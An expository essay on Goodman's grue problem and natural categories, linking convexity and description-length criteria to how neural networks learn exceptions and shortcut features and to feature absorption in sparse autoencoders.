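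Scorzato extends Goodman's trick to whole theories. Moving all the terms of a theory's equations to one side and calling the result Ξ turns the theory into "Ξ = 0", much like Lewis's "everything is F". The new formulation is logically equivalent to the old one, but its users would have to report every experimental result as a value of Ξ with a convex range of error. Such a range need not match a convex range of the quantities people actually measure, so in general "Ξ = 0" does not count as a formulation of the same theory.

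He tests the requirements on a joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. The theory assumes that people lie less than 1 per cent of the time, except for those who say they have lived in Bielefeld, who always lie. A believer can hide the exception by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who say they have lived there. "Ξ-people lie less than 1 per cent of the time" is then as short as the ordinary assumption. To benefit from the new word, however, the believer would have to use it throughout history and science, and every survey would have to ask whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld. Although no law of physics prevents this, the necessary records do not exist.

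Scorzato's proposal improves on Carnap's because people have less freedom to choose what their instruments can measure than to choose their words. But convexity doesn't rule out exceptions, and Scorzato points out that someone could combine good properties into a crude general rule with a long list of exceptions. Only the length of the description counts against such a theory, and length raises Avni's problem again. Scorzato includes the rules of logic and mathematics among a theory's assumptions, so anyone using a language with a "twentyzeros()" command would have to state what the command does, and that statement must itself be in some language.

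Scorzato thinks scientists can, in practice, estimate complexity in ordinary scientific language, because rewriting a theory with links to many fields is unlikely to make it much shorter. This is reasonable advice, but it gives existing vocabulary a role similar to its role in Goodman's theory of entrenchment. Scorzato partly accepts the comparison, since successful past theories influence what people record. He treats brevity as a working assumption, which he judges by how well it matches choices on which scientists broadly agree, and does not argue that shorter theories are more likely to be true.

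### Convex regions of a similarity space

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors had already used convexity against grue in 1990, applying it to whole properties, not just to errors of measurement. On his account, which *Conceptual spaces* (Scholz and Vosgerau, 2025) explains, the mind represents things as points in a space where similar things lie close together. The space for colour, for example, has the dimensions hue, saturation and brightness. A property is a region of the space, and it can be natural only if the region is convex, meaning that anything between two members is also a member.

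Green passes this test and grue fails it once we add a dimension for time. Suppose someone first examines a green emerald ten days before t and a blue one ten days after t. Both are grue. A turquoise stone first examined at t lies halfway between them in hue and time, but it is not grue because it is neither green nor blue.

The convexity test can also rule out a category with a single exception. If *short* lies among the other S-words in some space, the region for "starts with S, except *short*" has a hole in it, so it is not convex. But passing the test does not make a property natural. "Not black" is probably a convex region of the colour space, even though things that are not black have little else in common. Douven and Gärdenfors (2018), in *What are natural concepts?*, therefore also require natural concepts to be the cells of an optimally designed similarity space. Scholz and Vosgerau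 explain this design as a balance between being informative and being economical, for creatures with limited minds.

All of this depends on where the space comes from. A grue speaker could draw the same chart but swap the positions of green and blue for stones first examined after t. Grue would then be a single block, and green would split in two at t. Gärdenfors raises the worry that people could make their favourite properties natural by picking a suitable space. Mormann (1993) connects the problem with geometric conventionalism, the view that the choice of a geometry for physical space is partly conventional.

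However, researchers derive the space from human judgments rather than choosing it freely. They ask people how similar various things are and calculate an arrangement of points whose distances match the answers, a method called multidimensional scaling. People judge two green stones to be more alike than a green one and a blue one, whatever the date. Answers from grue speakers would produce a different space.

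Scholz and Vosgerau conclude that convexity solves the problem of abundance but not the problem of objectivity. The problem of abundance is that there are far too many possible categories, and any workable rule that selects a small set of them solves it. The problem of objectivity is to show that the selected categories match the world. Scholz and Vosgerau expect orcs, wizards and gods to pass Gärdenfors's tests, because people can represent them as economically as they represent tigers, but no investigation of the world will reveal anything about orcs.

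### Inherited standards of similarity

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that some sense of similarity must be innate. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his example of an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle. The animal will then respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If all stimuli seemed equally similar, it could never form a habit, because it could not treat anything new as another case of what it had already met.

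Quine argued that this sense works because of natural selection. Creatures whose inductions are always wrong, he wrote, have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes how people's inherited sense of similarity changes as they mature and eventually gives way to standards from scientific theory. Dolphins look like fish, for example, but biologists group them with other mammals.

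This plausibly explains why people use "green" and not "grue", but it doesn't justify the choice. Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, objects that bad reasoning can help a creature survive. A hiker who mistakes a bear for a boulder may die, while the opposite mistake does little harm, so evolution may favour people who see living things where there are none.

Goodman's problem widens the gap. If t is still in the future, all our ancestors lived before it. An animal whose expectations were due to switch from green to blue at t would so far have found food and escaped predators as well as any other. Natural selection could have removed animals whose switching dates have passed, just as examining emeralds rules out those dates, but later switches have not yet affected survival. Selection might still have favoured simpler nervous systems without a built-in date. That would explain why animals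 lack the switch, but it would not show that emeralds will stay green.

Scholz thinks the missing justification has to come from the world. Science can send rockets to Mars and prevent polio with vaccines, and he argues that the best explanation is that many scientific concepts capture real divisions in nature. This gives some reason to trust concepts that have worked in many fields. But those successes all happened before t, so they fit equally well with a world whose real divisions change at t and one whose divisions stay the same. Scholz can prefer the unchanging world only if his standard for good explanations already counts "grue" as odd.

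### The grain of the world

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a more relaxed view. He remarks that if people define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world", they should not be surprised when the world becomes awkward to describe or their predictions fail. He compares a grue language to a programming language that lacks multiplication and offers only the function

F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy.

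A programmer could recover multiplication from F, because F(x, y) − F(x, 0) − F(0, y) = 2xy. A sensible programmer would define multiplication this way once and then stop using F directly, or would switch languages.

Aaronson accepts that it is a real puzzle why green and multiplication are more natural than grue and F. But he thinks the puzzle concerns the world more than human concepts, and he doesn't expect an analysis of language to solve it. That seems right. His comparison between grue and F is less helpful before t, however. A programmer notices the trouble with F as soon as a calculation calls for multiplication, but someone who uses "grue" only to describe emeralds will find nothing awkward about it until t.

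### What a machine learner could use

A machine learner can often manage without a solution to the problem of objectivity, because its designer can give it a description language that has worked well so far without proving that the language is the right one. The AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) that successful AI requires solving some philosophical problems but only evading others, and he thought Quine's problem about natural kinds was probably one to evade.

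Lewis's account of natural properties explains what would make one description language better than another, but it includes no procedure that a machine could run. A designer who wanted to use it would have to consult physics and supply suitable variables by hand. A programmer could implement Avni's numbering method, but only after deciding when two inputs count as the same.

Scorzato's requirements are easier to apply to a robot than to a language model. A robot's camera and clock provide its basic quantities, and engineers can measure their errors. A language model trained only on text has no such instruments. Its basic inputs are tokens, which already reflect how people divide up the world in words.

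For a language model, human writing can partly play the role that evolution plays in Quine's account. People write "green" far more often than "grue", so a model that predicts text well will usually give "green" a higher probability and therefore a shorter code. If "green" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 in some context and "grue" has 1 in a million, their codes take about 10 and 20 bits. Goodman's entrenchment then becomes a difference in description length. This difference depends on what people have written, so a model trained on the writings of grue speakers would give "grue" the shorter code.

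Researchers can apply Gärdenfors's criterion to a trained network by taking the activations for two members of a category, calculating points between them and checking whether the network classifies those points as members too. The result depends on the network's own space, which may differ from the space derived from human similarity judgements. The test also doesn't account for how many bits an exception adds or removes. A category with a hole fails even if the hole matches a real exception in the data, whereas a two-part code would include the exception if it shortened the total description.

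## When does adding an exception shorten the description?

In the grue problem, the exceptional cases all lie in the future, but many ordinary generalisations have exceptions that people have already met. Penguins, for example, are an exception to the rule that birds fly. Once the description language is fixed, adding an exception shortens a two-part code if it saves more bits in encoding the data than it takes to state. The saving depends on how often the exceptional cases occur and how badly the general rule predicts them.

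### The exception threshold

Suppose a learner records whether each bird it meets can fly, and the receiver already knows the species. The learner's rule gives every bird a probability of 0.99 of flying. A bird that flies then costs −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.015 bits, and a penguin costs −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. The learner could add the clause "except penguins, which do not fly". If the clause takes 30 bits, and penguins cost almost nothing once it is in place, the learner has to weigh 30 bits now against 6.6 bits for every penguin. In general, an exception shortens the total description when

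(number of exceptional cases) × (bits saved on each) > (length of the clause).

Encoding four penguins without the clause takes 26.6 bits, so the description is shorter if the learner treats them as surprises. Encoding five takes 33.2 bits, so adding the clause shortens the description from the fifth penguin on.

The number of bits an exception saves on each case depends on how strongly the general rule predicted the opposite. If the rule gave birds only a 0.6 probability of flying, each penguin would take 1.3 bits to encode, and adding the clause would shorten the description only if there were at least 23 penguins. With a probability of 0.999, each would take 10 bits and four penguins would be enough. Exceptions to strong generalisations therefore need fewer cases to shorten the description than exceptions to weak ones.

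An exception clause can also shorten the encoding of the ordinary cases. If one bird in a hundred is a penguin and all the others fly, a clause covering penguins lets the learner raise the probability of flight for the other birds from 0.99 to nearly 1. Encoding the 99 flying birds for each penguin then takes about 1.4 fewer bits in total, which is enough for the clause to shorten the whole description once there are four penguins.

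Exceptions that have something in common can share a clause. Suppose the learner has met three ostriches, three emus, three rheas and three kiwis. A separate clause for ostriches would take 30 bits and save only 20, and the same is true for each of the other kinds. But all four kinds lack a keel, the ridge on the breastbone that anchors the flight muscles. If "except birds without a keel" takes 40 bits and saves 80 across the twelve birds, adding it shortens the description by 40 bits. A miscellaneous list of exceptions needs far more data to justify it than a list whose members share a trait that can be expressed in the language.

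### Exceptions in English grammar

In *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, Hsu and Chater (2010) apply the same calculation to real language. English speakers can say "I gave some money to the museum" or "I gave the museum some money", but with *donate* only the first pattern is grammatical. Children rarely hear anyone explain this. Hsu and Chater compare a grammar that treats *give* and *donate* alike with one that adds a restriction on *donate*. They use large collections of speech and writing to estimate how often each pattern occurs.

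The restriction adds 44.9 bits to the grammar. In a collection of spoken British English, it saves about 4.9 bits for each use of *donate*, including small savings on *give*, so an ideal learner needs about nine uses before the restriction shortens the description. A child hears roughly six million words a year, and at that rate nine uses take 1.3 years. If the learner's grammar already contains far more symbols, each symbol takes more bits to name, so the restriction adds 89.7 bits and the learner needs 18 uses.

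The verb *create* has a similar restriction: people say "I made her a sculpture" but not "I created her a sculpture". Stating this exception also takes 44.9 bits, but it saves only 0.4 bits per use in the same collection, so the learner needs 127 uses before the exception shortens the description. The saving is small because the forbidden pattern is already uncommon under the general rule for such verbs, so its absence is hardly surprising.

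Other restrictions differ much more in how long they take to learn. People can ask "Which team do you wanna beat?" but not "Which team do you wanna win?" when they mean that the team would win. Stating this restriction takes 158 bits. In the full British collection, it saves 0.13 bits per relevant question, and a child would hear such a question about once in five years. The ideal learner would therefore need more than 5,000 years to save 158 bits. The same learner would need about two days of adults' speech to children to find that *is* cannot be shortened at the end of a sentence, which rules out "Jimmy is shorter than she's".

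English speakers do learn the restriction on *wanna*, so the calculation must leave something out. Hsu and Chater suggest that learners may use other evidence, such as intonation, or innate biases. Learners may also represent the restriction as part of a more general rule that applies more often, much as the clause about keels covers four kinds of bird. The threshold therefore depends on the description language, which determines both the length of a clause and which cases count towards the threshold. These figures are for an ideal learner, so they don't show how people learn exceptions.

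### Rare but important exceptions

The number of cases needed before an exception shortens the description does not depend on how much the exception matters. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, show that a rule which saves Δ bits on a share π of cases improves expected prediction by about π × Δ bits per case. Suppose a forager's rule assigns a 0.99 probability of being edible to mushrooms with a certain appearance, and one in 10,000 of them is a deadly species. A clause for that species saves 6.6 bits each time it applies, or 0.00066 bits per mushroom. If the clause takes 30 bits to state, the forager needs to record about 45,000 mushrooms before adding it shortens the description. An equally long clause for an equally rare species that only causes a stomach ache would require the same number.

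Getting a learner to pick up the deadly species sooner requires changing the data or the objective, for example by adding pictures of that species or counting mistakes about it more heavily. The learner may then predict the deadly species well, but as Donoway and colleagues point out, the average improvement on ordinary data will still be small because the species is rare there.

### Clauses that save nothing

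Grue fails the test for a different reason. In the English speaker's code, its 25 extra bits don't shorten the description of any emerald examined before t, so no number of those emeralds can offset the extra length.

The category "starts with S, except *short*" does even worse in ordinary English. Because *short* starts with S, the exception takes bits to state and also adds bits to the description of every occurrence of *short*. A learner that counts the full description length has no reason to adopt this category, but a sparse autoencoder may still leave *short* out because its training objective includes only part of that length.

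### The crossover between two rules

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put the trade-off in a general form that also covers rules with no separate exception clause. They consider a learner that has to describe the labels of N examples, given the examples themselves. For a rule p, the expected total is

L(p) + N × (H + D(p)).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to state the rule. H is the average number of bits per label that no rule can save, because the labels are partly random. D(p) is the number of extra bits per label that the learner needs because the rule's probabilities differ from the true ones. H is the same for every rule, so only L(p) and D(p) affect which rule is chosen.

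The model cost is paid once, while the excess data cost is paid for every example. A complex rule that predicts better will therefore overtake a simple one when N reaches

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂),

where rule 1 is the simple one. In the penguin example, the difference in model cost is 30 bits. If one bird in a hundred is a penguin, the difference in excess data cost is 0.066 bits per bird. The crossover comes at about 450 birds, of which four or five would be penguins.

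Marty and colleagues use this formula to study shortcut features, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have no reliable connection to it. Their example is a network that sorts photographs into water birds and land birds. Water birds usually appear in front of water, so the network can do fairly well by using the background, but it will then fail on a duck in a field. The bird's shape is harder to learn but works in any setting. A still more complicated rule could also identify where each photograph comes from and use the patterns that hold there.

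With some invented costs, the three rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Model cost | Excess data cost per photograph | Shortest total when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 20 bits | 0.5 bits | below 1,200 |
| Shape of the bird | 500 bits | 0.1 bits | 1,200 to 50,000 |
| Shape, plus patterns particular to each place | 5,000 bits | 0.01 bits | above 50,000 |

The learner selects the crude shortcut when it has too few photographs, but with very many it selects an intricate rule that may fail at any place missing from the training data. The rule people would want lies in between, and Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the amount of data can sometimes keep the learner from replacing that rule with the intricate one.

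The shape rule may not have the shortest total at any number of photographs. If it took 4,500 bits to describe instead of 500, it would need 11,200 photographs to beat the background rule, but the place-dependent rule would beat the shape rule from about 5,600. The learner would switch directly from the background rule to the place-dependent rule at about 10,200 photographs.

### A test with coloured digits

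To test whether neural networks switch rules where the formula predicts, Marty and colleagues altered Colored MNIST, a standard task with coloured handwritten digits. They took the digits from a collection of 280,000 images and trained networks to classify each one as below 5 or at least 5. They could make the labels noisy by reversing a chosen share of them.

Each image belonged to one of two environments. In one, digits labelled low were green and digits labelled high were red, and in the other the colours were reversed. Colour alone therefore helped predict the label only if one environment was more common. In some versions, the rightmost column of each image also contained a watermark of 32 binary pixels. Each environment had its own bank of random watermark patterns, with none in common, so a network that had learned the patterns could tell which environment an image came from.

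One experiment tested the lower limit, with no watermarks or reversed labels and with three quarters of the images from one environment. Colour predicted the correct label for 75 per cent of the images, and shape predicted it for all of them. Even with a perfectly learned colour rule, encoding each label would take 0.81 bits, while a perfectly learned shape rule would reduce this to zero. The networks relied on colour when they had few training images and on shape when they had more.

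Another experiment tested the upper limit. The two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers reversed 15 per cent of the labels, which limited the shape rule to 85 per cent accuracy and meant that it needed at least 0.61 bits to encode each label. The colours matched the labels after this reversal, so a network that recognised the environment from the watermark could always infer the label from the colour. This required learning 100 watermark patterns, 50 for each environment. The networks relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more.

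The rule the networks switched to resembles grue, since red means "high" next to one arbitrary set of patterns and "low" next to another. But unlike grue's extra clause, the watermark rule can save up to 0.61 bits on every training image. The network would have no way to interpret the colour in an image with an unfamiliar watermark.

To predict the switches, the researchers estimated the model cost of each rule with the prequential code described earlier. For each rule, they shuffled all the other features in the data so that only the relevant one predicted the label. They then trained new networks on larger and larger samples and measured how well each predicted the next block of labels. The model cost is the total number of bits used above the final number of bits per label. For example, if the networks needed 1 bit per label for the first 200 images and none after that, the model cost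 would be 200 bits.

A network can also learn a feature only roughly. Knowing that a 0 is round and a 7 is angular takes fewer bits than knowing all the ways people write them. The researchers therefore included partly trained networks among the candidates and predicted that, for each amount of data, a network would use whichever candidate gave the shortest total description.

They then trained networks on the full task with different numbers of images. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. They defined the observed switching point as the number of training images at which the drop for one feature overtook the drop for the other. As the formula predicts, networks stopped relying on colour with fewer images when colour was less reliable, stopped relying on shape with fewer images when more labels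 were reversed, and needed more images to start relying on the watermarks when the banks contained more patterns. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, and most predictions were also close to the observed values.

### Limits of the test

The networks switched features more gradually than the theory predicted. Near a switching point, a network could use both the old and new features to some extent, but each candidate rule in the calculation used only one kind of feature. Marty and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their theory, since real tasks often involve many partly reliable features that interact. They also tested only small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, on simple images, because estimating a model's description length requires training a new network for each sample size.

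They measured model complexity by how quickly the same kind of network learned each feature separately, then used this to predict which feature it would use when several were available. The prediction could have failed, so the high correlation is informative, but it does not show that networks tend to learn rules that are short in English or in a programming language. The description language here consists of the network's design and training procedure, and the watermarks might be simpler than the digits for a different network.

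Donoway and colleagues stress that prequential measures depend on the training method as well as the data. For example, a higher learning rate may produce a better final network but worse predictions during training, which changes the total. Yang and colleagues give some support for treating the surplus bits as a model's description length. They prove that the surplus is, on average, at least the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights, using a code based on the weights that the same training procedure tends to produce. The proof assumes a condition that can fail if the network fits its training data badly or memorises it too completely. In their experiments, three badly fitted networks had a negative surplus, which cannot be a description length.

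The model's description may also get longer as the amount of data grows, because more examples can justify stating the weights more precisely. For the two-part code in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, the main part of this length is λ log n, where n is the number of examples and λ measures the complexity of the solution. If two rules differ by 10 in λ, the more complex one takes about 100 more bits to describe with a thousand examples and 200 more with a million. This delays the crossover but does not prevent it, because the number of bits saved on the data grows in proportion to n.

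### Shortcuts that survive more data

More data will not remove a shortcut that predicts the training labels as well as the proper feature does. In that case, D₁ − D₂ in the crossover formula is zero, so no increase in N will make the learner switch to the proper feature.

Robot training data come close to this case. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded robot episodes. When they told three of these models to put a spoon on a towel in simulation, the models picked up a can of cola instead. In another experiment, they trained a model with one instruction paired with viewpoint A and another with viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first one. The viewpoint alone had predicted the right action throughout training,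 so training did little to make the model use the words.

Xing and colleagues trace the problem to how the data were collected. Different laboratories contributed separate sets of recordings, each with its own few tasks and camera viewpoints. For two equally large sets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, they measure the link between task and viewpoint as 4/(C + 4), where 0 is no link, 1 is a perfect link, and C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the sets, in bits. If each set has a single task and a single viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has two equally common tasks and two equally common viewpoints, C is 4 and the link falls to 0.5. Filming the same tasks from several viewpoints weakens the link, because the task is then harder to infer from the viewpoint, but adding more recordings of the same kind does not change it.

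*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that training can favour a shortcut over the correct feature in a simple case. The network must learn whether two inputs are the same or different, but a simpler cue is also present. When the cue is correlated with the answer as strongly as possible, it eventually suppresses the correct feature during training. A two-part code would also choose the simpler cue if it predicted the answer equally well. But the proof relies on how gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights step by step, so networks can behave like compressors here without minimising any description length.

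### Rules tied to the training environment

Evidence for the upper limit outside the laboratory task is more mixed. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four collections, which they treated as four hospitals. They compared networks trained on one hospital's images with networks trained on two, and tested both on images from the same two hospitals. They divided the test images into four groups by hospital and whether the patient had the disease, and recorded the lowest group accuracy. Adding the second hospital lowered this figure in 43 per cent of comparisons.

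Adding the second hospital's images had created a new shortcut. Doctors recorded pneumonia in 6.8 per cent of the images in one collection and 1.3 per cent in the other, so a network that can tell where an image was taken can improve its guess without looking at the lungs. For a model that knows nothing else about the patient, this saves only about 0.012 bits per image. Over the roughly 285,000 training images from the two collections, however, the saving is about 3,500 bits, which could offset the length of a fairly elaborate rule for recognising the hospital.

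The pattern of errors suggests that many networks used such a rule. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where the worst group did worse, accuracy rose on the images that the hospital shortcut classifies correctly and fell on those it gets wrong. However, the researchers changed the mixture of data along with the amount, so this is not a clean test of the upper limit. When they kept the total number of images the same, adding the second hospital was harmful in 51 per cent of comparisons, up from 43 per cent, so the extra images themselves had been helping.

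Models that analyse tissue samples show a similar conflict. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a study of ten such models by de Jong and colleagues. For nine of them, the researchers could identify a sample's medical centre from the model's representation with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy. This information can affect diagnoses. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), performance generally fell as centre and diagnosis became more strongly linked in the training data, although two models trained on both images and text held up well on breast cancer samples.

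But *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also cites a comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which models trained on more data tended to be less affected by the medical centre, with a correlation of 0.692. A simple reading of the upper limit would suggest the opposite. The models may have differed in other ways, so the correlation does not show that the extra data made them more robust. If the extra data did help, one possible reason is that larger collections draw on more centres. A rule tied to particular centres then needs more clauses, each covering a smaller share of the data, while a rule about the disease works for all of them. The coloured digit experiment, by contrast, had only two environments, however many images the networks saw.

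## Why do sparse autoencoders learn categories with arbitrary exceptions?

Sparse autoencoders often learn a "starts with S" category that leaves out words such as *short*. Their training objective measures how active the autoencoder's parts are, and leaving out *short* reduces that activity. The exception makes the category longer to describe, but the objective doesn't measure description length.

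### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the activations of one layer of a language model for one token. Networks seem to represent many more features than x has numbers by giving them slightly overlapping directions, so a researcher learns little from any single number. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to separate the features. It has thousands of units, usually many more than x has numbers. Each unit has encoder weights e, which determine when it is active, and a decoder direction d, which determines what it adds to the output.

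For each token, the autoencoder first calculates the activity of every unit:

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ).

The product eᵢ · x is larger the further x extends along the encoder weights of unit i, and bᵢ is a constant. Activity can't fall below zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the decoder directions, each multiplied by its unit's activity:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c,

where c is another constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

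‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty on total activity, weighted by λ. The penalty keeps most units at zero on any token, hence the name "sparse". In the standard design, every decoder direction has length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activity and doubling every direction. Some designs instead drop the penalty and limit how many units can be active.

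Sparse autoencoders are trained without category labels. Researchers usually name a unit afterwards by looking at the tokens that activate it most. If *sand*, *seven* and *silver* top the list, "starts with S" is a natural name, and researchers can't tell from the list that the unit doesn't activate on *short*.

### Why leaving out *short* lowers the loss

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and the word *short* by perpendicular unit vectors s and h. If we ignore everything else about the words, the activations are s for *sand* and s + h for *short*. "Starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child, because the child never occurs without the parent.

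An autoencoder with two units could give each feature its own unit, using s and h as both the encoder weights and the decoder directions. Both units then have an activity of 1 on *short*, for a total of 2.

The autoencoder could instead merge the S direction into the second unit, whose decoder direction becomes (s + h)/√2. Dividing by √2 keeps its length at 1. An activity of √2, or about 1.41, then rebuilds s + h exactly, provided the S unit stays off. If the S unit were still active on *short*, the output would be 2s + h.

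The encoder can keep the S unit off on *short* by using the weights s − h. The unit's activity is then s · (s − h) = 1 on *sand* and (s + h) · (s − h) = 1 − 1 = 0 on *short*. The merged unit has encoder weights √2h, which give 0 on *sand* and √2 on *short*.

| Word | Activations | Activity with separate units | Activity with a merged unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *sand* | s | 1 (S unit) | 1 (S unit) |
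| *short* | s + h | 2 (S unit 1, "short" unit 1) | 1.41 (S unit 0, merged unit 1.41) |

Both arrangements rebuild both words perfectly, but the penalty is lower when the S unit has an exception. This is called feature absorption, because the narrower "short" unit has taken over the S content of *short*. The S unit can't absorb the "short" unit in the same way, because it would then add some of the "short" direction to *sand*.

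Training changes weights in small steps, so it also matters whether the arrangements in between are improvements. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that they are. Let δ be the share of the S direction that the second unit has taken over. With decoder directions of length 1, the total activity on *short* is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²).

The total falls continuously from 2 when δ is 0 to 1.62 when δ is 0.5 and 1.41 when δ is 1. In the version that Chanin and colleagues analyse, the merged direction can be longer than 1, and the total falls from 2 to 1. Reconstruction stays perfect in both versions, so no part of the loss increases.

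The reduction in total activity can be larger than in this example. A real network represents much more about *short* than its first letter, including its meaning and part of speech. If the part of the activations specific to *short* is five times as long as the S part, separate units have a total activity of 6, while the merged unit has an activity of √26, or about 5.1. Including the S direction in the merged unit therefore adds only about a tenth as much activity as a separate S unit would.

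In the penguin example from the last section, the exception clause took 30 bits to state and didn't shorten the description until the fifth penguin. In the autoencoder, the exception clause is the "− h" in the encoder weights, which the loss doesn't penalize. So a single occurrence of *short* in the training data is enough to make the exception worthwhile, as long as the autoencoder has a unit for that word.

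### Simulations with known features

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with four known features, all perpendicular to one another in a 50-dimensional space. One feature occurred in 25 per cent of the data points and the others in 5 per cent each. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four units recovered all four perfectly.

The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only when the common feature did, still in 5 per cent of the data points. The common feature's unit stopped responding whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's unit took on a mixture of both directions. The units for the two independent features remained correct. Because nothing else had changed, this is good evidence that nesting causes the exceptions.

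The exceptions were less clear-cut when the parent feature varied in strength, because a merged unit adds parent and child in a fixed ratio and can't match every combination. When both features had a strength of 1, the parent's unit was still weakly active, at 0.22, to make up the difference. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its unit switched off completely. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. They also found a weaker form when the child occurred without the parent 5 per cent of the time. In that case, the parent's unit had an activity of 0.67 when both features were present and 1 when the parent occurred alone.

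Autoencoders that limit the number of active units have no activity penalty, but they also produced absorption in a simulation with 12 features. Merging a parent feature into its child leaves room under the limit for another active unit, which can reduce the reconstruction error.

### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models by studying the first letters of words, because they could list with certainty which words belong to each category. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and used the autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 units from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for that model. They also trained their own autoencoders on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

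Each prompt gave the model example words with their first letters, such as *tartan* with T, and then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. The researchers recorded the activations at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the activations best separates words starting with that letter from the rest. They then looked for the unit whose encoder weights were closest to that direction.

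None of the autoencoders matched the probes at recognising first letters. In one with about 16,000 units, 59 of them active on an average token, unit 6510 seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean being active on every S-word and nothing else. But it was not active on *short*, although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Unit 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", was active instead.

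Unit 1085's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of unit 6510's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) But unit 1085 was about five times as active on *short* as unit 6510 usually is on S-words, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

The researchers then switched off one unit at a time and measured how much the model's score for the correct letter fell, relative to its average score for the other letters. On *short*, switching off unit 1085 had a far larger effect than switching off any other unit. After they removed the probe's direction from unit 1085, switching it off had no significant effect. The model was therefore relying on the S content inside the "short" unit, not on some other property of the word.

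To measure how common this was, Chanin and colleagues first had to allow for feature splitting, in which several narrow units replace a broad one as an autoencoder grows. In one autoencoder, for example, one unit responded to words starting with a lowercase *l* and another to words starting with a capital *L*. Together they cover the letter, so neither is a gerrymandered version of it. The researchers therefore grouped such units before looking for gaps. They counted a word as absorbed when it met all of these conditions:

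1. The probe classified the word correctly, but every unit in the letter's group was off.
2. The unit with the largest effect on the model's answer had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction.
3. That unit's effect was at least 1.0 larger than the effect of any other unit.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe classified correctly. Every autoencoder tested showed some absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and the rate varied widely between letters. It was higher in autoencoders with more units, which have more narrow units to take over parts of a broad one. It was also higher in those with fewer active units per token, where the pressure to save activity is stronger.

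Allowing more units to be active per token replaced one kind of error with another. In the sparsest autoencoders, the letter units were rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In the least sparse, they caught more of the right words but were also active on many others. The best compromise was usually between 25 and 100 active units per token, depending on the layer, and even there the units did worse than the probes.

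The measured rates probably understate the problem. They exclude words on which the letter's unit is only weakly active and words whose first letter is represented by several narrow units together. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so switching off units at the word has little effect. However, spelling may be unusually prone to absorption because every occurrence of a word like *short* starts with S, whereas many ordinary categories overlap without one containing the other.

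### Why nested units are unstable

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a more general result for an idealised autoencoder whose activities are optimised for each data point rather than computed by a single-layer encoder. At an optimum, no unit is active only when another unit is active, unless the two have the same decoder direction.

His example is a "dog" unit and a "labrador" unit. All labradors are dogs, so if both units matched their names, the dog unit would be active whenever the labrador unit was. Turning the labrador unit's direction slightly towards "dog" would then let the dog unit be less active on every labrador, which would lower the total activity. This change would be limited if the labrador feature sometimes appeared without the dog feature. The labrador unit would then add some unwanted "dog" to the output, and the dog unit couldn't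 subtract it because activity can't be negative.

For any pair of units, Dorrell's condition can be written as

1 − cos θ ≤ M / m.

Here θ is the angle between the two decoder directions, m is the labrador unit's average activity over all the data, and M is its highest activity on any data point where the dog unit is off. If the labrador unit is never active without the dog unit, M is zero, so cos θ has to be 1 and the two directions are identical.

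An autoencoder can satisfy the condition by dividing the dogs into categories that don't overlap. In feature splitting, each breed has its own unit. In absorption, the labrador unit covers labradors and the dog unit covers all other dogs. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as a kind of feature splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

The exceptions look arbitrary because they depend on which other units the autoencoder has learned. A unit that seems to mean "starts with S" may really cover only the S-words that have no unit of their own. *Short* is missing because the autoencoder happens to have a unit for it, which no one could predict from the word's spelling. Another autoencoder, with more units or different training text, could have different exceptions.

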